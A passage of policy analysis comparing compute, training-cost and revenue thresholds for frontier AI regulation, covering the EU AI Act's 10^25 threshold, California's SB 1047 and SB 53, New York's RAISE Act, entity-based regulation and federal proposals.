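In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). This order is awkward because clearer criteria would help developers rebut the presumption and help officials designate models below the threshold. In April, the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although governments and experts had urged it to and developers were about to release tens more models above 10^25 operations (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

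The 10^25 threshold probably still applies, since the Commission does not appear to have adopted a new number by early December 2026. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but the Commission had earlier said it preferred to keep the threshold separate from such reforms.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

The Commission could avoid repeated disputes of this kind by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, a threshold at one-tenth of it would be 5 × 10^25. Once someone trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed this relative threshold between 2025 and 2028, while the number above a fixed 10^25 would rise from 22 to 48 a year. The 90% ranges for the relative threshold are wide, from 6 to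 35 models, but they don't grow much over time, so a regulator could plan its staffing.

A relative threshold also makes the choice between operations and money less important. If developers pay similar prices for compute, a run that uses one-tenth as many operations as the largest run also costs about one-tenth as much, so regulators don't need a price index. The American limit on H200 sales to China has the same advantage, because it is a percentage of sales to American customers.

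But the threshold would depend on information that a few companies control. A leading developer could keep a very large run secret, which would keep the threshold low and subject smaller rivals to duties they would otherwise avoid. It could also announce a huge run early to push the threshold up. One exceptional run would raise the threshold even without manipulation. If a company trained a model with 20 times as many operations as anyone else, every other developer's model would fall below the threshold, though none had become safer. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the growth trend of several leading models, which would make it less sensitive to a single company.

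Developers would also find it harder to plan, since a rival's announcement could change their duties during a training run. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator fixes the threshold for three months at a time. Erben and colleagues would rather have a permanent expert body adjust the threshold after reviews twice a year and publish the range it expects for later thresholds. Leading training runs roughly double in size every six months, so the body would have to allow for that growth when setting each threshold.

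## California's SB 1047: an operations test joined to a $100 million test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure from a cyberattack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and it never took effect.

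### Where 10^26 came from

The figure of 10^26 entered American policy with Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023). The order told the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and to update the criteria regularly. Until then, companies had to report three things:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
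- any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second

About 101,000 H100s can perform 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a company able to reach the model threshold in about a month would also have had to report its cluster. The order didn't specify a number format, and at 8-bit precision about 50,000 H100s would have reached the cluster threshold.

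State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to two investment firms that opposed the bill, Wiener (2024) defended the threshold as a clear way to exclude models already known to be incapable of critical harm. No model then on the market had used that many operations, and developers had tested existing models for dangerous abilities.

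The bill also adopted the cluster threshold but dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. Operators of such clusters would have had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill did not include the lower threshold for biological models.

### From "or" to "and"

Until June 2024, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough operations that its developer could expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This second condition fixed a level of ability, so it would have covered models trained with fewer and fewer operations as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled every year, about 1.1 × 10^25 operations would have been enough by 2026.

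Wiener may not have intended this. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the words "in 2024" had stayed in the text by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. Without them, developers would have compared their models with current models trained with 10^26 operations, and the standard would have risen with the state of the art.

Start-ups, open-source developers and academics worried that the bill would cover them. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, published in May, Wiener (2024) described meetings with all three groups and promised to consider a new definition. Soon afterwards, he announced the $100 million condition at a public event and said the bill was aimed only at the "absolute largest models", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The 5 June amendment, shown in an earlier version of the bill from the California Legislature,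 deleted the comparison of abilities and joined the two remaining tests with "and".

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blamed industry lobbying for the change and wrote, "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead. Long live the $100 million." Because the tests are joined by "and" rather than "or", a model has to pass both, so the threshold in practice is 10^26 operations or the number that $100 million buys, whichever is larger. Adding the money test could therefore only reduce the number of models the bill covered.

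In 2024, it wasn't obvious which of the two tests was harder to meet. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) treated them as roughly equal. With H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations cost $139 million in 16-bit arithmetic, so any run that met the operations test also met the $100 million test. In 8-bit arithmetic, they cost $69 million, as Clark had calculated that spring, so a run needed 1.44 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million and be covered by the bill.

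### Reading the clause

The final bill required developers to calculate the cost from "average market prices of cloud compute", even if they owned their chips. This avoided arguments about depreciation and interest. But the clause didn't specify a type of chip, a length of contract or a way to take the average. It also didn't mention utilisation, which affects the cost of a given number of operations because clouds charge by the hour. With H100s at $2 an hour, a run of just over 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic costs $93 million at 60% utilisation and $278 million at 20%. An efficient developer could therefore have stayed below the $100 million threshold with the same number of operations that put a less efficient one above it.

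The developer had to use prices "at the start of training". The June version used "at the time of training", which could have meant several prices over a run of two to four months. A single date is simpler, but the bill didn't define when training starts. A developer that expected prices to rise could have begun a small part of the run early to use the lower prices.

The developer would have "reasonably assessed" the cost without an official price. After one adjustment for 3% inflation, the threshold in 2026 would have been about $103 million. In October 2026, 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic on H100s cost $95 million at the average price in actual transactions and $123 million at the median advertised price. Both figures seem to be reasonable assessments, but only the second exceeds the threshold.

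The maximum fine also depended on market prices. It was 10% of the computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. An earlier version of the bill based the fine on the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. Mowshowitz welcomed the change because it made it harder for a company to reduce its fine with creative accounting.

### Who could change which number

From 1 January 2026, the dollar amounts were to rise each year with California's consumer price index. By 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to start revising the operations thresholds every year, taking into account which models had proved dangerous, but it would have had no power to change the dollar amounts.

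The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed letting a state agency change the operations threshold, for two reasons. Models trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause critical harm, so the threshold might need to fall, or models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, so it might need to rise. The agency could have handled only the second case. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have brought in almost no models, because training also had to cost more than $100 million, and a run of that size costs only about $14 million at $2 an hour. The committee recognised part of this problem and said that the legislature might have to change the dollar figure if 10^26 operations became cheaper than $100 million.

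Supporters of the bill favored the $100 million test partly because no agency could change the figure. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained that the agency would have "unchecked discretion" to extend the law to start-ups. A fixed sum of money limited how far the agency could extend it.

### The smaller test for fine-tuning

Under the final bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. The June version set the threshold at 25% of the operations used for the original model, which a company could calculate only if it knew the original figure.

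Andreessen Horowitz objected in early August that the bill had no money test for fine-tuning, and that three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. The objection about money was correct, but the three models were irrelevant because their developers had trained them from scratch, and the operations test applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The amendments of 15 August added the $10 million test for fine-tuning, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors. Calvin presented the sum as permanent protection for people who build on open-source models.

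At $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million in 16-bit arithmetic, so the $10 million test would have made no difference at first. With computing prices falling and the $10 million adjusted for consumer prices, the test would have begun to make a difference after about four years.

Neither number measures whether fine-tuning is dangerous. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The original developer would have remained responsible for modified copies until someone else had fine-tuned them using nearly a third of the compute threshold for a new model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee such copies would be safe.

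The August amendment may have removed much of this responsibility. Read literally, the final definition of a modified copy included fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. This was probably a drafting error, since it left out the cheap modifications the committee was worried about.

### How fast the threshold would have risen

A sum of money D buys D ÷ p operations, where p is the price of one operation. If consumer prices rise 3% a year, D is multiplied by 1.03 each year. If computing gets 27% cheaper each year, p is multiplied by 0.73. The number of operations that the sum buys therefore grows each year by a factor of

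1.03 ÷ 0.73 = 1.41

and the time it takes to grow tenfold is

log 10 ÷ log 1.41 = 6.7 years

The 27% comes from the Cleveland Fed's index of chip prices. Estimates of operations per dollar cited by Heim and Koessler and by Erben and colleagues imply a similar fall of 26% to 28% a year. At the slower 19% that the index shows after 2019, growing tenfold would take 9.6 years.

Almost all of the drift comes from cheaper computing. Adjusting the threshold for inflation with the consumer price index moved it in the wrong direction, but only slowly. Without that adjustment, the yearly factor would be 1.37 and the tenfold increase would take 7.3 years.

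The table starts in mid-2024 with H100s that cost $2 an hour and run 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. For simplicity, it applies the 3% adjustment from the first year and assumes the agency leaves the operations threshold at 10^26.

| Years after mid-2024 | Dollar threshold | Operations it buys | Threshold in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | $103 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
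| 2 | $106 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 4 | $113 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 7 | $123 million | 8.0 × 10^26 | 8.0 × 10^26 |

Better algorithms would have widened the gap further. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model trained with 1.4 × 10^26 operations after two years is as capable as one that would have taken 1.3 × 10^27 at the start. Developers could then have trained models equivalent to ones trained at 13 times the original threshold without any duties under the law.

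Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, hoped this wouldn't matter much. He reasoned that the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a run, so by the time a model of a given ability fell below the threshold, someone else would already have trained and tested a stronger one. This argument is reassuring about unexpected abilities but less so about misuse, because one company's safeguards don't protect a rival's model.

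### When the start date decides

Prices moved the other way in 2026. Suppose SB 1047 had become law and a developer planned a run of just over 10^26 operations on B200s. At 40% utilisation, the run would take 30.9 million chip-hours, so it would cross a $103 million threshold at $3.34 per chip-hour.

The table gives the cost at Ornn's B200 prices for three starting dates, assuming that using half as many bits per number doubles the speed and leaves utilisation the same.

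| Start of training | Price per chip-hour | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | $2.31 | $71 million | $36 million | $18 million |
| Late April 2026 | $4.95 | $153 million | $76 million | $38 million |
| Late November 2026 | $9.07 | $280 million | $140 million | $70 million |

A training run in 16-bit arithmetic would have been exempt if it began in early March, but not if it began seven weeks later. The March price probably reflected only a few deals, so a court might not have accepted it as an average market price. The price change would still have made planning difficult, because the duties applied before training began. A company that had to postpone an exempt run from March to April would unexpectedly have needed a safety plan, security measures and a way to shut the model down.

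The number format matters as much as the date. With 8-bit numbers, only the November run exceeds $103 million, and with 4-bit numbers, none does. A developer who could train in a shorter format without losing much quality would get almost the same model for half or a quarter of the assessed cost. An operations test would give the same result for all these runs.

The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* had predicted this kind of unequal treatment, but as a result of falling prices. A company that crossed the threshold would stay under the law permanently, while a competitor that trained the same model six months later for less money would have no duties. The letter called this "nonsensical". It is a good objection to a money test, and it also applies when prices rise, except that the earlier company then benefits.

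### Three ways to cost one run

The coalition also objected that the cost of a training run isn't always clear. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 vary widely with the method. The final run cost about $78 million at cloud rental prices, or about $40 million for just the electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. Buying all the hardware would have cost around $800 million, but OpenAI could use the same chips for other work afterwards.

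SB 1047 would have calculated cost using the cloud price, which is usually higher than the cost of owning the chips because it also covers the cloud company's profit and the hours when chips sit idle. In the earlier example, 10^26 operations cost $139 million on rented chips but $55 million to $71 million, before electricity, on owned chips. If the bill had used each developer's own costs, many large companies could have stayed below $100 million by buying their chips, while a start-up that rented the same chips could not have.

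The Chinese company DeepSeek used the rental method when it reported that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million, multiplying about 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure surprised many people who compared it with the total spending of American AI companies, but DeepSeek had stated that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. The final run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so V3 would have been far below both of SB 1047's thresholds.

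Counting all research spending would give a better idea of a company's resources, but it would require rules for dividing the cost of experiments among the models that benefit from them, and regulators would need access to the company's accounts. The bill counted only the computing for a single model, and a start-up that has raised $100 million can't spend all of it on one run. Andreessen Horowitz seems to have had something like total research spending in mind when it called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" and pointed out that many AI start-ups had raised more than that to pay for training.

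The R Street coalition also worried that regulators would have a reason to investigate companies' finances. Using market prices mostly avoids this, since an official can calculate the cost from the type of chip, the number of hours and the starting date, without seeing any accounts.

### The case for a money test

A money test is a simple way to protect small companies. A company that can't spend $100 million on one training run isn't covered by the law, whatever happens to chips or algorithms. After the June amendment, Mowshowitz thought it absurd to claim that the bill threatened academics or small businesses. An operations test can't protect them in the same way, because the cost of a fixed number of operations normally falls every year.

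Andreessen Horowitz inadvertently supported the money test when it compared SB 1047 to the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. This is a fair criticism of a fixed operations threshold, but a dollar threshold would have stopped covering phones long ago.

Cloud companies would also have found it easier to judge whether a customer's computing was worth $100 million than whether it had reached 10^26 operations. They know how many chip-hours a customer has rented, but often not the customer's utilisation or number format.

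These are good reasons to use money to exempt companies, but they don't make it a good measure of a model's danger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published after the veto, argues that the money spent on a model is even less closely related to its performance than training compute is. The B200 example supports this, since the same operations cost four times as much in late November as in early March. A money test keeps pace with what a small company can afford, but the legislature would still have to amend it if cheaper models became dangerous.

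### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, framed the issue as a choice between regulating models by "the cost and number of computations" and evaluating their actual risks. He thought a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so that a large model would have faced strict rules even for basic tasks, while a small one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data would have faced none. Newsom agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

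His criticism applied to both units and gave no reason to prefer either. Some of it described gaps the drafters could have filled. The comparison of abilities deleted in June would have covered smaller models that performed as well as large ones. The executive order had a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data, which are probably the clearest example of small, specialised models that could be dangerous.

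In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these points while the bill could still be changed. He said the veto left developers of powerful AI with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only voluntary commitments. Four months later, President Trump revoked the executive order, ending the federal reporting requirement.

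*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* addresses Newsom's main argument more directly. Someone has to decide which models to test, and testing every new model for dangerous abilities would cost start-ups far more than a threshold that exempts them. Transformer therefore recommends that regulators use compute to select models for testing, then impose restrictions based on the results. It expects new dangers to appear first in the largest models, because the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

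This is a convincing answer to the idea that regulators could evaluate risk instead of counting operations. It is weaker on small models, because once a dangerous ability has appeared in a large model, cheaper ones will eventually have it too, and *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* explicitly sets that problem aside. Newsom's complaint about sensitive data and critical decisions also has little to do with a bill about mass casualties. Other laws can deal with those uses whatever the size of the model.

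### Indexing to the price of computing

The legislature could have tied the $100 million to the price of computing instead of to consumer prices. When the H100's rent rose from $2 an hour to $2.74, the threshold would have risen to $137 million, which would have bought as many operations as $100 million did at the old price. The money test would then have had no effect, because 10^26 operations cost $190 million at the new price, more than the threshold. A dollar threshold that exactly follows the price of an operation is equivalent to an operations threshold, except that it also includes any errors in the price index.

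A quality-adjusted index of chip prices would give a different result. In the earlier example of two chips launched five years apart, the price per operation fell by 53%, but the index fell by 65% because it also adjusted for extra memory. Tied to that index, a $100 million threshold would have dropped to $35 million, which buys about a quarter fewer operations than $100 million did at the start.

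Adjusting the $100 million for consumer prices makes sense if the sum is meant to set how large a budget a developer needs before the law applies. A company that can spend the adjusted amount can probably afford a safety plan whatever chips cost. The adjustment is a poor choice if the sum is meant to identify models that could cause critical harm, which was the purpose the bill set for the agency's yearly reviews. SB 1047 used the cost of a single run for both purposes. A legislator could instead use operations to select the models and the size of the whole company to exempt small developers.

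## New York and California, 2025–2026: from training cost to company revenue

In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, with the same two tests as SB 1047: more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. Nine months later, New York replaced the cost test with the revenue test from SB 53, a newer California law that puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

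### New York's first version

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains the text that the legislature passed. It applied to "large developers", companies that had trained at least one covered model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. They had to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

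The act valued computing at average "published" cloud prices in the United States when training began, and counted only the final training run. The word "published", which SB 1047 had left out, probably refers to advertised prices. In October 2026, 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic on H100s cost more than the $100 million threshold only at advertised prices.

The act did not adjust the $100 million for inflation or let an agency change either number, so falling prices would have loosened its test almost as fast as they would have loosened the one in SB 1047.

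### A $5 million test for distilled models

The act also covered some much cheaper models made by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Ordinary text shows the student only which word came next, but the teacher can also give a probability for every possible next word. The student therefore learns more from each example and needs far fewer operations to train.

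Under the act, a model distilled from a covered model was also covered if its final training run cost more than $5 million. The text includes no reason for setting the test in money. A minimum was useful because a large developer may distil many small models for phones or narrow tasks, and few of these need a safety plan. But a minimum set in operations would have worked just as well. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys 3.6 × 10^24 operations. At Ornn's prices for the B200, it would have bought 7.0 × 10^24 in early March 2026 and 1.8 × 10^24 in late November.

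In practice, the clause mainly extended the duties of companies that had already trained a full-size model to cover their smaller distilled models. A company that only distilled other developers' models, at $6 million each, would not have become a large developer until its 17th model, when its total passed $100 million. The clause also applied only to models distilled directly from a full-size one, so a model distilled from another distilled model was exempt.

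*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the teacher model's compute towards the student's total instead. If that includes the compute used to train the teacher, every student of a teacher trained with 10^26 operations meets the operations test and a money test is unnecessary, but the rule would then cover even the smallest students.

### SB 53 and its two levels of duties

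Senator Wiener returned in 2025 with a milder bill, SB 53. The July version set a threshold of 10^26 operations, with no dollar figure, and would have let the Attorney General update the threshold from 2027, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Legislators later added a revenue test at $100 million and raised it to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

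The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A large frontier developer, one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments, and report to the state on risks from models it uses internally.

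The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

The count of operations includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, which is a sensible response to the growth of post-training. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no separate threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", so a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model probably isn't one. SB 53 also has no clause on distillation.

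No state agency can change the numbers, but the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The updates are meant to keep "frontier model" referring to the most advanced models and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

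Revenue does well on the first two criteria, since a company knows last year's sales before it starts a run. A count of operations does well on the first but is hard for outsiders to check. A cost test like SB 1047's is weak on the first, because prices can change between planning a run and starting it. The department may also suggest tests based on what models can do, and it must follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

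### Why the two states chose revenue

The California legislature's stated reason, written into SB 53, was to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that such companies might one day develop dangerous models and need further legislation. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, includes letters from both sides. Anthropic supported the bill and argued that smaller companies were less likely to build powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens.

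The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk, whatever the size of its developer. They cited a group of experts that Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), warned that tests based on company size could miss small but influential developers such as DeepSeek, and could cover huge companies in other industries that were only trying out AI. The report suggested that training compute might be the "most attractive option", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). LawAI, a legal research institute, agreed that compute thresholds combined with other tests were preferable for the time being.

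These are reasonable objections to revenue as the only test, but SB 53 also requires 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of that, so removing the revenue test would not have brought it under the law. A supermarket chain trying out AI is also unlikely to use that many operations to train a model. Developers below $500 million in revenue still have the lighter duties, though the industry groups wrote as if they had none.

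New York Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the RAISE Act with a text that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and got a new state office to oversee AI, but they lost the cost test and the ban on releasing unsafe models. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment also removed the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

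Hochul's stated reason was to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that industry lobbyists had also argued for uniform state laws. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology companies, welcomed the change as a step away from a patchwork of rules. Uniformity is a good reason to use the same test as California, whichever test California had chosen. In these statements, Hochul, the lobbyists and Tech:NYC did not claim that revenue is better than training cost at finding dangerous models or the companies that make them.

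City & State points out that many AI companies have raised millions or billions from investors but have little or no revenue. It adds that the cost test would have covered companies in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower. But the test would have covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on a training run, far more than DeepSeek reported for V3.

### What revenue measures

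Revenue is the money a company earns from sales before subtracting costs. Auditors check it for listed companies, and a private company can give a regulator its accounts. The figure doesn't depend on utilisation, number formats or the rental price of an H100, and it is the same whether a developer owns its chips or rents them. But it includes all of a company's sales, which may have nothing to do with AI.

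The table shows how both versions of the New York law would apply to four invented developers. Training costs are based on H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation. SB 53 would give the same results as the amended version.

| Developer | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $3 billion from investors and $20 million in revenue; trains a model with 2 × 10^26 16-bit operations for $278 million | All duties | Lighter duties |
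| Retailer with $20 billion in revenue; its small AI unit trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 8-bit operations for $76 million | None | All duties |
| Retailer with $20 billion in revenue; trains only small models | None | None |
| Laboratory with $20 million in revenue that belongs to the retailer; trains the $278 million model | All duties | All duties |

The most serious gap involves the first laboratory, which could have the most capable model in the world and still not need a plan for catastrophic risks. The test also lags behind a company's growth, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that earns $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 has only the lighter duties until January 2028.

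The retailer's AI unit shows the opposite problem, though a smaller one. The retailer can afford to write a safety plan, and its model met the operations threshold. The cost test exempted the model only because the engineers used 8-bit numbers.

The retailer's laboratory has all the duties because both laws count the revenue of a developer's affiliates as well as its own. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same owner. Without this rule, any large company could avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. SB 53 doesn't define "control". If a large company owns 30% of a laboratory and appoints some of its directors, lawyers could argue about whether the company's revenue counts. When a large company buys a controlling share of a laboratory, the laboratory's duties increase even though its models are the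 same.

Revenue can also be ambiguous when a developer sells through a cloud company. Suppose customers pay $600 million to use a model and the cloud company keeps 20%. Depending on the contract and the accounting rules, the developer may report $600 million in revenue or $480 million. Only the first figure exceeds the threshold. The law uses the term "gross revenues" but doesn't specify how to treat such sales.

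Still, the effect of a revenue threshold changes much more slowly than that of a cost threshold. SB 53 doesn't adjust its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, so if prices rise 3% a year, the threshold will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, the law's operations threshold will cover more and more developers, but the revenue threshold would exempt the smaller ones from the full duties.

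### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a law should select companies directly rather than through their models. Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar, and Ball later joined the White House's science policy office.

They argue, in part, that training compute is becoming a worse sign of ability. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better the longer it spent on each answer, and a few months later the small o3-mini matched it in mathematics and coding. They think o3-mini was probably trained with well under 10^26 operations. They also expect the count to get harder to define. For example, a developer might use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a new model with few operations. States could disagree about whether the new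 model is covered, and developers would have a reason to look for ways to stay just below the threshold.

Other risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is good at working autonomously but lacks dangerous biological knowledge that a weaker one has. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the company. A drug, by contrast, usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

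A company-based law also does not need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust and combine models, so a rule that required a report for each new model would have to specify how large a change makes a model new. A company could instead report every few months on everything it is training or using.

They suggest, as an example, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This measures a company's AI work better than revenue does, because it leaves out a retailer's grocery sales and can cover a laboratory that has no customers. The expert group warned about customary measures of company size that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, so its warning applies less to this test. But $1 billion is a high threshold. The first laboratory in the table would be exempt unless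 its salaries, experiments and other research cost at least another $722 million that year.

Measuring research spending also brings back the problem of valuing equipment. Suppose a company buys $3.6 billion of chips for AI research. If the law counts cash spent, the company exceeds the $1 billion threshold in the year of purchase and may fall below it the next. If the law counts yearly depreciation, the chips add $600 million a year over a six-year life or $1.2 billion a year over a three-year life. The sample wording doesn't specify how to count equipment. It also limits the test to research aimed at human-like reasoning across many subjects, so companies could dispute which projects count.

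Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company could split its spending among several legal entities to keep each below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few leading developers, this would be obvious. Their reply seems right, and SB 53's rule on affiliates is one way to treat related companies as one.

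Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the other objection, that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a law about the largest companies won't cover the people who build or misuse them. They admit that they have no very good answer. They recommend making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and argue that the leading companies would still need special rules because new dangers would appear at those companies first. The same objection applies to high thresholds measured in operations, but a regulator can at least lower those to reach a particular kind of model. Lowering a spending threshold would bring in whole companies, including many with no dangerous models.

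They also describe a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the law. SB 53 comes close, because its duties cover internal security and governance as well as models. But its safety plans apply only to models above the threshold, so a small model as capable as o3-mini could fall outside them.

### Proposals for a federal law

By August 2026, three states had laws that required safety plans from leading developers, and Congress was considering several bills, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted one bipartisan proposal, the Great American AI Act, in June (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The White House had urged Congress in March to override state AI laws. The California and New York laws stand until Congress or a court overrides them.

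A proposal from ARI, an advocacy group, would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Like the first version of the RAISE Act, this test would include the laboratory with little revenue and exempt the retailer's AI unit. It adds up spending on all models, so a developer couldn't avoid it by keeping each run cheap. But a company that stopped training would fall outside the law after a year, even if millions of people still used its model.

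A federal regulator would review the operations threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on abilities. Companies that followed the federal rules would automatically satisfy any state requirements that were no stricter. States could still set stricter rules, so a developer might have to track its training spending for the federal government and its revenue for California and New York.
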